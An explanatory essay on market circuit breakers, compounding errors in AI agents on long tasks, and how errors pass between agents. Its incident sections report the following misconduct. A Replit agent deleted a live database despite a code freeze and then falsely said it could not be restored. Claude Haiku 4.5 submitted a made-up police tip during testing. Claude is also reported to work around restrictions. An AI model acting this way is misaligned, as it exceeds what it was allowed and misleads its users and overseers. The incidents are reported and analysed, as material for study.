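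Price bands and trading halts may limit a fall in a share's price about equally well when they use the same price range and time window. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) reports this result from a simulated market in which mistaken orders pushed the price down and stop-loss orders added to the fall. The result covers mistaken orders in a single stock, and the paper includes a warning against extending it to falls with other causes.

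### What happened when breakers tripped

The first US market-wide halt came on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for 30 minutes (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2017). Prices dropped rapidly after trading resumed, and 24 minutes later the market hit its next limit and closed for the day. It steadied the next morning. Regulators then replaced the point limits with much wider percentage limits.

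China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both limits tripped on the first trading day, 4 January, with seven minutes of trading between the first halt and the second. They tripped again on 7 January, ending the session in 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the breaker the same day.

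| | First halt | Further fall needed for the next halt | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | About 2.6 points | Market closed early |
| China, 4 and 7 January 2016 | 5% | 2 points | Market closed early both times |
| US, four days in March 2020 | 7% | 6 points | No second halt |

The US breaker next tripped in March 2020, four times in ten days, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The index never reached the 13% limit. In the cases in the table, the market reached its second limit only where that limit was less than three percentage points beyond the first. The cases are few and come from very different markets, but they suggest that closely spaced limits are risky. If prices are moving by several percent an hour, they can easily cross a gap of two points, and anyone who wants to sell before the market closes has to do so immediately.

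Halts in single shares can cause a different problem. On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower and more than a thousand single-security halts followed, many of them in exchange-traded funds. These funds hold baskets of shares, and arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its basket. When some of those shares are not trading, nobody knows exactly what the basket is worth. When the fund itself is halted, traders cannot buy it even if it is underpriced. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The halts were meant to protect each security separately, but they interrupted this arbitrage, which may also have broken down in 2010.

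Cryptocurrency markets had no market-wide trading halt on 10 October 2025, when prices plunged and exchanges force-closed billions of dollars of leveraged bets, in which traders borrow most of the money. Someone who uses $1,000 of their own money to buy $10,000 of a currency loses the whole $1,000 if the price drops 10%, so the exchange's software sells the holding before that point to make sure the loan is repaid. The sale pushes the price down, which triggers forced sales of other traders' holdings.

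These forced sales are themselves an automatic safety measure that protects each exchange from bad debts, but they harm the wider market. An exchange that halted alone would have done little to stop this feedback loop, since the same currencies trade around the clock on many other exchanges. Its customers would have been unable to sell or add protection while prices elsewhere kept moving.

### The magnet effect

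A circuit breaker may also cause the fall it is supposed to stop, a problem economists call the magnet effect. If traders expect a halt soon, they may sell early to avoid being stuck, and their sales push the price towards the limit.

In a model by Chen and his co-authors, this can happen even if nobody panics. The model covers one trading day and one share, whose final value depends on news that arrives during the day. Investors are either optimists or pessimists. The optimists have accurate beliefs and, in this example, hold 90% of the wealth. The pessimists hold the other 10% and value the share about 2% lower. If the price falls 5%, trading stops for the rest of the day.

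1. While the market is open, the price is an average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth. If the optimists think the share is worth $100 and the pessimists $98, it trades at about $99.80.
2. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. This is safe enough as long as they can sell when bad news arrives.
3. Once trading stops, they can no longer sell. A large enough fall before the end of the day would wipe them out, so they repay their loans before the halt.
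4. The pessimists then have to put all their money into the share, which they will do only at $98. A group with a tenth of the wealth now sets the price.
5. Everyone can see this coming, so the optimists start to sell before the price reaches the limit. Each piece of bad news now moves the price further than it otherwise would.
6. Larger price swings make it more likely that the price will hit the limit.

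A quarter of the way through the day, the breaker lowers the share price by at most 1.2%, but it has a much larger effect on volatility, the typical size of price swings. Just before a halt at that time, volatility reaches 6% a day, compared with about 3% without a breaker. Later halts do less damage because investors are locked in for a shorter time.

Surprisingly, the price swings grow more when pessimists hold less of the wealth. If they held half, the share would trade at about $99 and could fall only $1 before reaching their valuation. With a tenth, they make the price fall $1.80.

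In the model, the breaker also has a benefit. It makes the largest daily price ranges, above 6.5%, less common, although ranges between 4.5% and 6.5% become more common. A tighter limit increases both the benefit and the harm. Chen and his co-authors also warn that a regulator who sets the limit using data from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trip, which may be part of what went wrong in China.

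The result depends on some strong assumptions. In the main model, news can move the share's value by any amount, however little time is left, so the optimists avoid having any debt when trading stops. Chen and colleagues also tested a model that limits how far the value can move in a day. The results were similar if the optimists held 30% or 60% of the wealth. At 90%, the figure used in the main example, the breaker instead raised the price and reduced volatility. The model also assumes that the market works perfectly without a breaker, so there is no problem for a halt to fix. The early version of the paper presents this assumption as a way to isolate the costs. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), concludes that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall.

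Other models assume that the market malfunctions. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling market to a bank run, with people selling mainly because they expect others to sell first. Under some conditions, a halt can stop such a run. A halt may therefore break the loop if people are reacting to each other, but it stops useful trading if they are reacting to real news.

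### Do traders rush to beat the halt?

To test their model, Chen and his co-authors studied trades from 2013 to 2020 in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the Flash Crash. They measured how far the market was from its next halt at each moment. As the market neared a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicts. Volatility also rose faster the closer the market got.

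This evidence is useful but not conclusive. A market near its 7% limit has just fallen a long way, and large falls usually come with high volatility and heavy trading whether or not a halt is near. The acceleration close to the limit is stronger evidence, although days that get that close are rare and unusual in other ways.

Two other studies found the opposite. Researchers at WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, examined the four US halts of March 2020 and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before them. After the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The exchanges have an interest in showing that their safeguards work, but Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar conclusion about automatic trading interruptions. Trading slowed and volatility eased as prices approached the limit,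 and after falls, prices partly recovered.

Clapham's study covered both limits that the exchange published and limits that it kept secret. Traders can rush to beat a limit only if they know where it is, so a magnet effect should appear mainly at the published ones. The slowdown appeared at both, which is good evidence that fear of the halt was not driving trading in that market.

The findings may be compatible, because the length of the halt differs. In the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day. An investor who expects trading to resume in 15 minutes has much less reason to sell at a bad price. The model therefore fits the second limit in China, which closed the market for the day, much better than the 7% limit in the United States. Even in China, the seven-minute fall on 4 January could have been a reaction to bad news that the first halt had delayed.

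A different trigger might also help. In a mathematical model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), a breaker that responds to volatility instead of price has a weaker magnet effect. Chen also recommends considering direct signs of market failure, such as disorderly trading, as well as how far the market has fallen. He saw no obvious signs of failure before the March 2020 halts and suspects that the market would have been fine without them.

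### Why the benefit is hard to measure

Chen's suspicion is hard to test because nobody can observe the same day without the halt. Prices often steady after a steep fall anyway, as buyers look for bargains, so a calm reopening is weak evidence that the halt helped. Suppose the market would settle after 60% of 7% falls without a breaker. It would then settle after four halts in a row about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13), even if the halts had no effect. The four halts of 2020 also took place during a single crisis, so they provide less evidence than four halts in separate crises would.

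Researchers could instead compare halted days with near misses, such as a day when the index falls 6.8%, but these are rare too, and the breaker may have affected them. If traders sold early because they feared a halt, or held back because they expected one, the near miss does not show how the market would have behaved without a breaker. Simulations can run the same day with and without a breaker, but the results depend on assumptions about how traders behave, as the two versions of Chen's model show.

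Trading pauses in single shares are easier to study than market-wide halts because there are thousands a year. A researcher could compare shares whose offers sat at the edge of the price band for 14 seconds with those that reached 15 seconds and paused. The two groups should be similar apart from the pause. Even a clear result would apply only to five-minute pauses in single shares, and would not show whether regulators should close the whole market after a 20% fall.

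### AI-driven trading

Several authorities have asked whether circuit breakers designed for people and older programs will suit AI. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) judged the risks from AI in financial markets to be contained so far, but said existing breakers "may need to be re-parameterized" as markets change. It also warned that poorly designed breakers can worsen volatility.

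One IMF concern is that trading firms have their own circuit breakers. Many programs reduce their positions or shut down when markets become volatile, which protects the firm but removes a buyer when one is most needed. Suppose ten firms would each buy 1,000 contracts, but all switch off when the price has fallen 3%. Demand for 10,000 contracts then disappears at once. If their limits were spread evenly between 2% and 7%, only about 2,000 would disappear with each further percentage point. The IMF thinks AI could make this worse if firms buy similar models and set similar limits, or better if newer models can keep trading in conditions that make older programs shut down.

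There is limited evidence that AI already changes how markets behave. The IMF found that three AI-driven funds, a very small sample, traded more during the turmoil of March 2020. It also found that prices seem to react more accurately in the first 45 seconds after the US central bank publishes its minutes than they did before large language models. However, that comparison uses only 15 events from each period and dates the change to 2017, long before most traders could have used such models.

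In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that risks from AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly" (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). By April, the Bank was planning simulations of AI agents in trading, with a focus on herding, where many traders make the same move together (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which it denied.

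Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that having a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent "is unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Her main worry about trading is that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could amplify volatility, FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports. Computer Weekly says regulators are considering market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

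Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, so they can halt trading without identifying who or what is placing the orders. A kill switch aimed at faulty AI would have to identify the orders that came from it, which is difficult if hundreds of firms use the same model in different ways. Halting all trading is less precise than blocking only those orders, but much faster.

The length of the halt may matter more than the trigger. A pause works by bringing in new buyers or new information. If most traders rely on the same model, they could return after five seconds, or five minutes, with the same orders. The halt would then have to last until a person had checked the model or other investors had stepped in. This is a reason to test how groups of similar agents behave after a halt as well as before it. The Bank's simulations could provide evidence, but for now the case for changing the breakers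 is mostly theoretical.

### Using circuit breakers elsewhere

Markets are unusually well suited to circuit breakers because prices provide a quick measure of trouble, which many other decision chains lack. A breaker that stopped a Patriot battery from firing when the number of missile tracks on its screen jumped might have helped on the night when false tracks filled the screens, but it would also disarm the battery during a real mass attack, which would cause the same jump.

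Someone must also have the authority to stop every part of the chain that can keep the error going. US regulators can halt all the stock exchanges together, but no one could do the same for cryptocurrency exchanges in October 2025. This is easier within one organization. Knight, for example, could have disconnected its own router at any time.

Finally, the halted state has to be reasonably safe. Shareholders still own their shares during a 15-minute halt, though those who have borrowed money may be in difficulty. A ship under missile attack cannot safely pause its defenses. Restarting also needs care. A Patriot launcher in Iraq fired as soon as it came off standby. Exchanges avoid an abrupt restart by holding an auction before normal trading resumes.

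Of the military cases, planned strikes like the one at Minab come closest to meeting all these conditions. Central Command controlled the whole target list, the reported alerts about old intelligence could have been used to measure trouble, and a strike on a fixed building could be delayed. A breaker could have suspended all strikes on the list whenever more than, say, 5% of its targets had unresolved alerts.

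## AI agents on long tasks

In the military and trading cases, errors passed between separate programs and people. An AI agent uses one language model for nearly every step and may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. How far the agent gets depends on how often it makes an error and what happens after the first one.

### The agent loop

An agent works by repeating four steps:

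1. The language model reads its context, the text that contains the user's instructions and a record of the work so far.
2. It decides what to do next, such as searching a folder or running a test.
3. It writes a tool call, a short command that ordinary software carries out.
4. The software adds the result to the context, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time or cost.

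Most of the agent's information comes from its context. If the model wrongly concludes in round five that nobody uses a certain file, that conclusion may still be in the text it reads in round fifty. This feedback loop can spread errors or correct them. If a mistake causes a test to fail, the failure also enters the context, and the model can use it to find the mistake.

### From accuracy to task length

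With independent steps and no repairs, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length of task that an agent completes half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

The same formula works for other success rates if they replace 0.5.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
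|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, n, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles n. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests made up of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

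### Self-conditioning

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task designed to show whether models can carry out a long plan once they have it. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary contained all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

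The first tests covered models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce that result, which is too high to fit a nearly perfect first step.

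The researchers also scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. This matches the narrow definition of a per-step error. Accuracy on this measure fell as the task went on, possibly because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a long context from the effect of earlier errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the invented answers were correct, any decline had to come from the length of the context. Accuracy fell further when some were wrong, and the drop grew with the share of wrong answers. They call this effect self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to predict how a text continues, and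 a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Larger models stayed accurate for more turns but were no better at handling errors planted in their history. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when that history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, largely avoided the problem. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on had about the same accuracy whether all the earlier answers were wrong or all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training these models to produce correct results may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. They also suggest an effect from the software removing the working from earlier turns, so that the model reasons through each turn afresh.

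Other remedies were less reliable. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only if the agent doesn't need the earlier ones. Telling models to recheck their total at every turn had mixed results. Some models ran out of context sooner, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Self-conditioning makes errors more likely once the context contains earlier ones, so it cannot cause the first error. It doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, but it matters for tasks that can tolerate a few mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate with a clean record, and each earlier error adds one percentage point. Over 100 steps, it makes about 1.7 errors on average, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1%. Over 300 steps, it makes about 19 instead of three, which may be too many to repair even if it could have repaired three.

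How often this happens in realistic work is harder to estimate. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They estimate that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the planted errors, because an agent that lacks a skill will also fail repeatedly in the same way, and the annotations cannot show whether the first failure caused the second. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that judging single steps in these tasks is subjective.

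A 2026 study of 23,392 agent episodes found that reliability fell steeply as software tasks got longer but hardly changed as document-processing tasks did. One possible reason is that each change to a program builds on earlier ones, while a mistake on one page of a document often doesn't affect the next.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Researchers usually can't count the steps in real work, so they measure its length in time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert would need for a task that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may be faster or slower.

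In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's data could be explained by a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves every time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord thought it fitted the data well, which would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He left open whether it would hold for other kinds of task.

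METR itself fits a different curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR uses logistic regression, an S-shaped curve based on the logarithm of task length, and the data determine how steeply it falls. The two curves can differ a lot. METR first estimated that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A logistic curve through those two points gives the following results:

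| GPT-5 | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Length completed 80% of the time | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Length completed 99% of the time | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Success rate on tasks of about 9 hours | 6% | 24% |

If the logistic curve is more accurate, assuming a constant hazard overstates the agent's reliability on short tasks and understates it on long ones. But the figures for 99% and nine hours are extrapolations, so they are less trustworthy than those in the first row.

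A reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models gives another reason to doubt a constant hazard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI take almost any shape. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 98% of 2-minute tasks should succeed on only about 74% of 30-minute tasks (0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74).

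A mixture of tasks could explain the flatter curve. An agent that always completed one half of all tasks and never completed the other half, whatever their length, would have a 50% success rate at every length and no half-life. Real agents probably lie somewhere between this extreme and Ord's model. The difference matters to users because a second attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the first if failures are random, but useless if the agent cannot do that kind of task.

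### Does compounding doom long tasks?

Some critics have used compounding to argue that language models can never do long tasks reliably. Sinha and colleagues trace the assumptions behind their formula to a 2023 talk by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes its output piece by piece, each piece based on what came before.)

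The strongest form of the argument requires only that training can never reduce the error rate to zero. An agent that makes one error in 100,000 steps and cannot recover has a 50% chance of failing within about 69,000 steps. On tasks ten times that long, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Recovery may not help much, because the model that has to detect the mistake is the one that made it, its context now contains the mistake, and some actions cannot be undone.

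This reasoning holds if the error rate cannot fall below some floor and most errors are fatal, but the record so far gives little support to either premise. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026), reports that public models reach 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. Under the formula, the rate of unrepaired errors would have to fall by 90% each year to produce that growth.

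METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning. The pessimistic argument leaves out the ability to adapt to mistakes. Suppose a 27-hour task has one critical step for each minute of human work, or 1,620 steps. Without any repairs, an agent would need a per-step accuracy of about 99.96% to succeed on half its attempts. If it repaired nine errors in ten before they did harm, it would need only 99.6%.

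The exact horizons are uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), the January version of the test, included only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more certain than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

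Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software and research tasks. METR's November tests included some work that calls for judgement, and there the models did worse. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff did not find a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

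*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the most sceptical reading of the evidence, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the two companies. Naam's analysis implies that their models complete 80% of real tasks only up to a length of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Real requests are often vague, and some may be impossible, as Naam discusses. Such requests would lower the success rate at every length, even if the agent made no mistakes. But people who deploy agents also have to deal with vague requests, so the lower figures may be the better guide for them.

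AI agents already complete many long tasks that the simplest argument about compounding errors would rule out, particularly when they can use a test or a proof checker to detect mistakes. The argument still largely holds when they have no such check, or when the first serious mistake is irreversible.

### What a 50% success rate leaves out

A 50% time horizon is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to which tasks an agent can be left to do unattended. An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of its 27-hour tasks. For 99% reliability, tasks could be no longer than about 24 minutes under Ord's model, or about six minutes under a logistic curve as flat as GPT-5's. A company that ran 100 of these shorter tasks a day would still average one failure a day.

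The success rate also doesn't measure how an agent fails. One agent might stop and report that it is stuck, while another reports success and hands over broken work. Both could score 50%, but the second leaves the user to discover the problem, perhaps after other work already depends on the broken part.

Failures also vary in cost. Suppose that a completed task is worth $500, that half the runs succeed, and that most failures cost nothing. The agent earns an average of $250 per run. If one run in 1,000 also destroys data worth $1 million, that adds an average loss of $1,000 per run, for a net loss of $750. Even if every run completed its task, the agent would still lose an average of $500 per run if successful runs destroyed data just as often. A test that examines only the finished work might not detect the damage.

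### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which contained records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

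In replies that Lemkin published, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done. If the empty results did trigger its actions, the agent first erred by treating an unexpected reading as damage to repair, then erred again by acting despite the freeze.

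The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. Like a reviewer who sees only the machine's screen, he was relying on the system that had caused the damage for information about it.

The code freeze was an instruction in the agent's context, so it was closer to Citigroup's soft warnings than to a hard limit. It worked only if the model obeyed it at every step. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said that the company was separating the databases used for development from those used by live applications. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, however badly it reasons. With this separation, someone must approve or carry out every change to the live system, which is slower, but few users need an agent to make such changes in seconds.

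### A false tip to the police

Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly because the data had disappeared. Another agent's mistake in July 2026 left no such sign. The AI company Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips from the public.

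At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the text, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details or sending anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The task also made the mistake more likely, because the obvious thing to do on a page with a tip form is to fill it in. A longer list of prohibitions might have covered this case but still missed others. If the model had worked on a copy of the page on a test server, it could have submitted any form without reaching the police.

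Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action. Another is running commands on outside servers through a basic software flaw. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, since no restriction blocked the model.

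No person reviewed the submission before the model sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police, who had known nothing about the tip until then, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The logs had contained the evidence all along, much as Knight Capital's 97 emails had, but such records help only if a person or a program checks them for problems.

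The tip did little harm because the police website's software had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. This was partly luck, since a more detailed made-up tip might have passed the filter and sent detectives after an innocent person. There would then have been only as much time to stop the error as the detectives took to act. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

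## Errors passed between AI agents, and checks that catch them

Developers often split a long task among several AI agents, so that one collects facts, another does calculations and a third writes the report. Each agent starts with a fresh context, which limits self-conditioning, where a model's own mistakes lead it to make more. But an agent that has only the previous agent's output to work from has little chance of noticing errors in it.

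### A false number becomes a conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed planted errors through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A Researcher, the only agent that saw the company filings, extracted figures from them. An Analyst then calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned the results into prose, and a Reviewer checked the text for consistency.

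In one illustration, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3%. The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chains, and the Reviewer approves the analysis as sound. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so by the illustration's numbers, true costs fell by about 4%. The Analyst and the Reviewer followed their instructions, but the Writer added a cause that no figure supported.

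Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions, then tried two detectors on each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which had no sources and could only judge whether a claim looked suspicious. The other was a simple program that compared numbers with reference figures.

| Output checked | Form of the error | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
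|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | Raw fact | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | Calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | Prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | Approved conclusion | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

A checker can compare a raw fact with one line of a filing, but once the fact has become "8.3%", the checker has to work backwards to the number behind it. Part of the fall in detection may be harmless, because a detector cannot find a number that the Writer left out. In a later run without any checks, only 60.7% of the planted numbers still appeared in the final report. However, conclusions based on the omitted numbers may remain.

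In that later experiment, which used agents built on a different model, Singh and Pawar placed an automatic check at each of the three handovers. Each check compared numbers with reference values and attached corrections for the next agent. This cut the share of planted numbers in the final report from 60.7% to 16.2%. A single check at the end reduced it only to 58.4%, and they conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method.

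The comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because the final check could only report errors, while the gates could also have them corrected. In the first experiment, the program still detected 67.1% of the errors in the finished reports. A final check that could send a report back for correction might therefore have done much better, though this would have meant repeating some or all of the work.

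### Why the escape rates do not multiply

The three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar multiply these escape rates to predict how many errors will survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

In the chain with gates, 16.2% of the errors survived, about one and a half times the formula's prediction. In the first experiment, 23.7% reached the final report without either detector finding them, but the formula does not apply there because that chain had no gates and ran on a different model.

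Singh and Pawar attribute this gap to numbers that the gates failed to match because they had been rounded or reformatted. Such a number is likely to get past every gate, so the gates shared a weakness, as the bank's two fraud programs did, and their misses overlapped. If the misses had been independent, the three gates together would have flagged 89.4% of the errors. They flagged 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% that the first gate flagged alone.

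The 89.3% figure also makes the last gate look worse than it was. Singh and Pawar calculate all three rates from the full 346 errors, but only about a quarter of these were still in the text at the last gate. That gate flagged 10.7% of the 346, or roughly four in ten of the errors it could have found.

Their advice to check facts as soon as they come in still seems sound, since the first gate accounted for nearly all of the gates' benefit. All three gates together added only about 0.9 seconds per report and needed no calls to a language model. But they made the reports less coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chain with only a final check. In about a third of the cases a gate caught, the wrong number disappeared but the right one did not replace it. The gates also depend on trusted reference figures, which are easier to find for company accounts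 than for a legal argument.

### What later agents can rebuild

A later agent is much more likely to undo an early error if it can see the original task. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 maths problems with four small language models. Each chain had four stages, and the researchers planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first. In the strict version, every later stage saw only the message from the stage before. In other versions, one or more later stages also saw the problem.

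The table's first two results columns show how much of its normal accuracy each chain kept after the planted error. The last two show accuracy with no planted error.

| Model | Kept, strict chain | Kept, all later stages see the problem | Strict chain, no error | One direct call, no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 69% | 57% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 71% | 69% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 23% | 71% | 83% | 78% |
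| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 96% | 20% | 52% |

Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the stage right after the error. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of accuracy kept from 37% to 76% and lengthened the text the models processed by only about 7%. When the researchers replaced the problem's words with blanks, the share dropped to 22%, so the gain came from the content rather than the extra length. Adding all the earlier messages did not help, because they also contained the planted error.

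Bu and colleagues also added an inspector agent to look for mistakes. An inspector that could not see the problem changed no results with either Qwen model. Letting it see the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. On chains with no errors, an inspector that could not see the problem lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama. Singh and Pawar's Reviewer also lacked the source material, since it had no filings to compare the report with.

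A simpler remedy may be to avoid splitting the task. In the last two columns, one direct call beat the strict chain for three of the four models, and the small difference for Phi-4 could be chance. But the problems were short, and the models were small and had their reasoning mode switched off. A task that needs several sets of tools, or more text than fits in one context, may have to be split anyway.

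*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports on chains of three agents that all saw the original prompt. Between the first agent and the third, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. This fits Bu's result but adds little support, because each model seems to have kept the same place in the chain. The first agent's average score is exactly that of GPT-5.3, and the third agent's is exactly that of Llama 3. The improvement may only mean that Llama 3 made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3.

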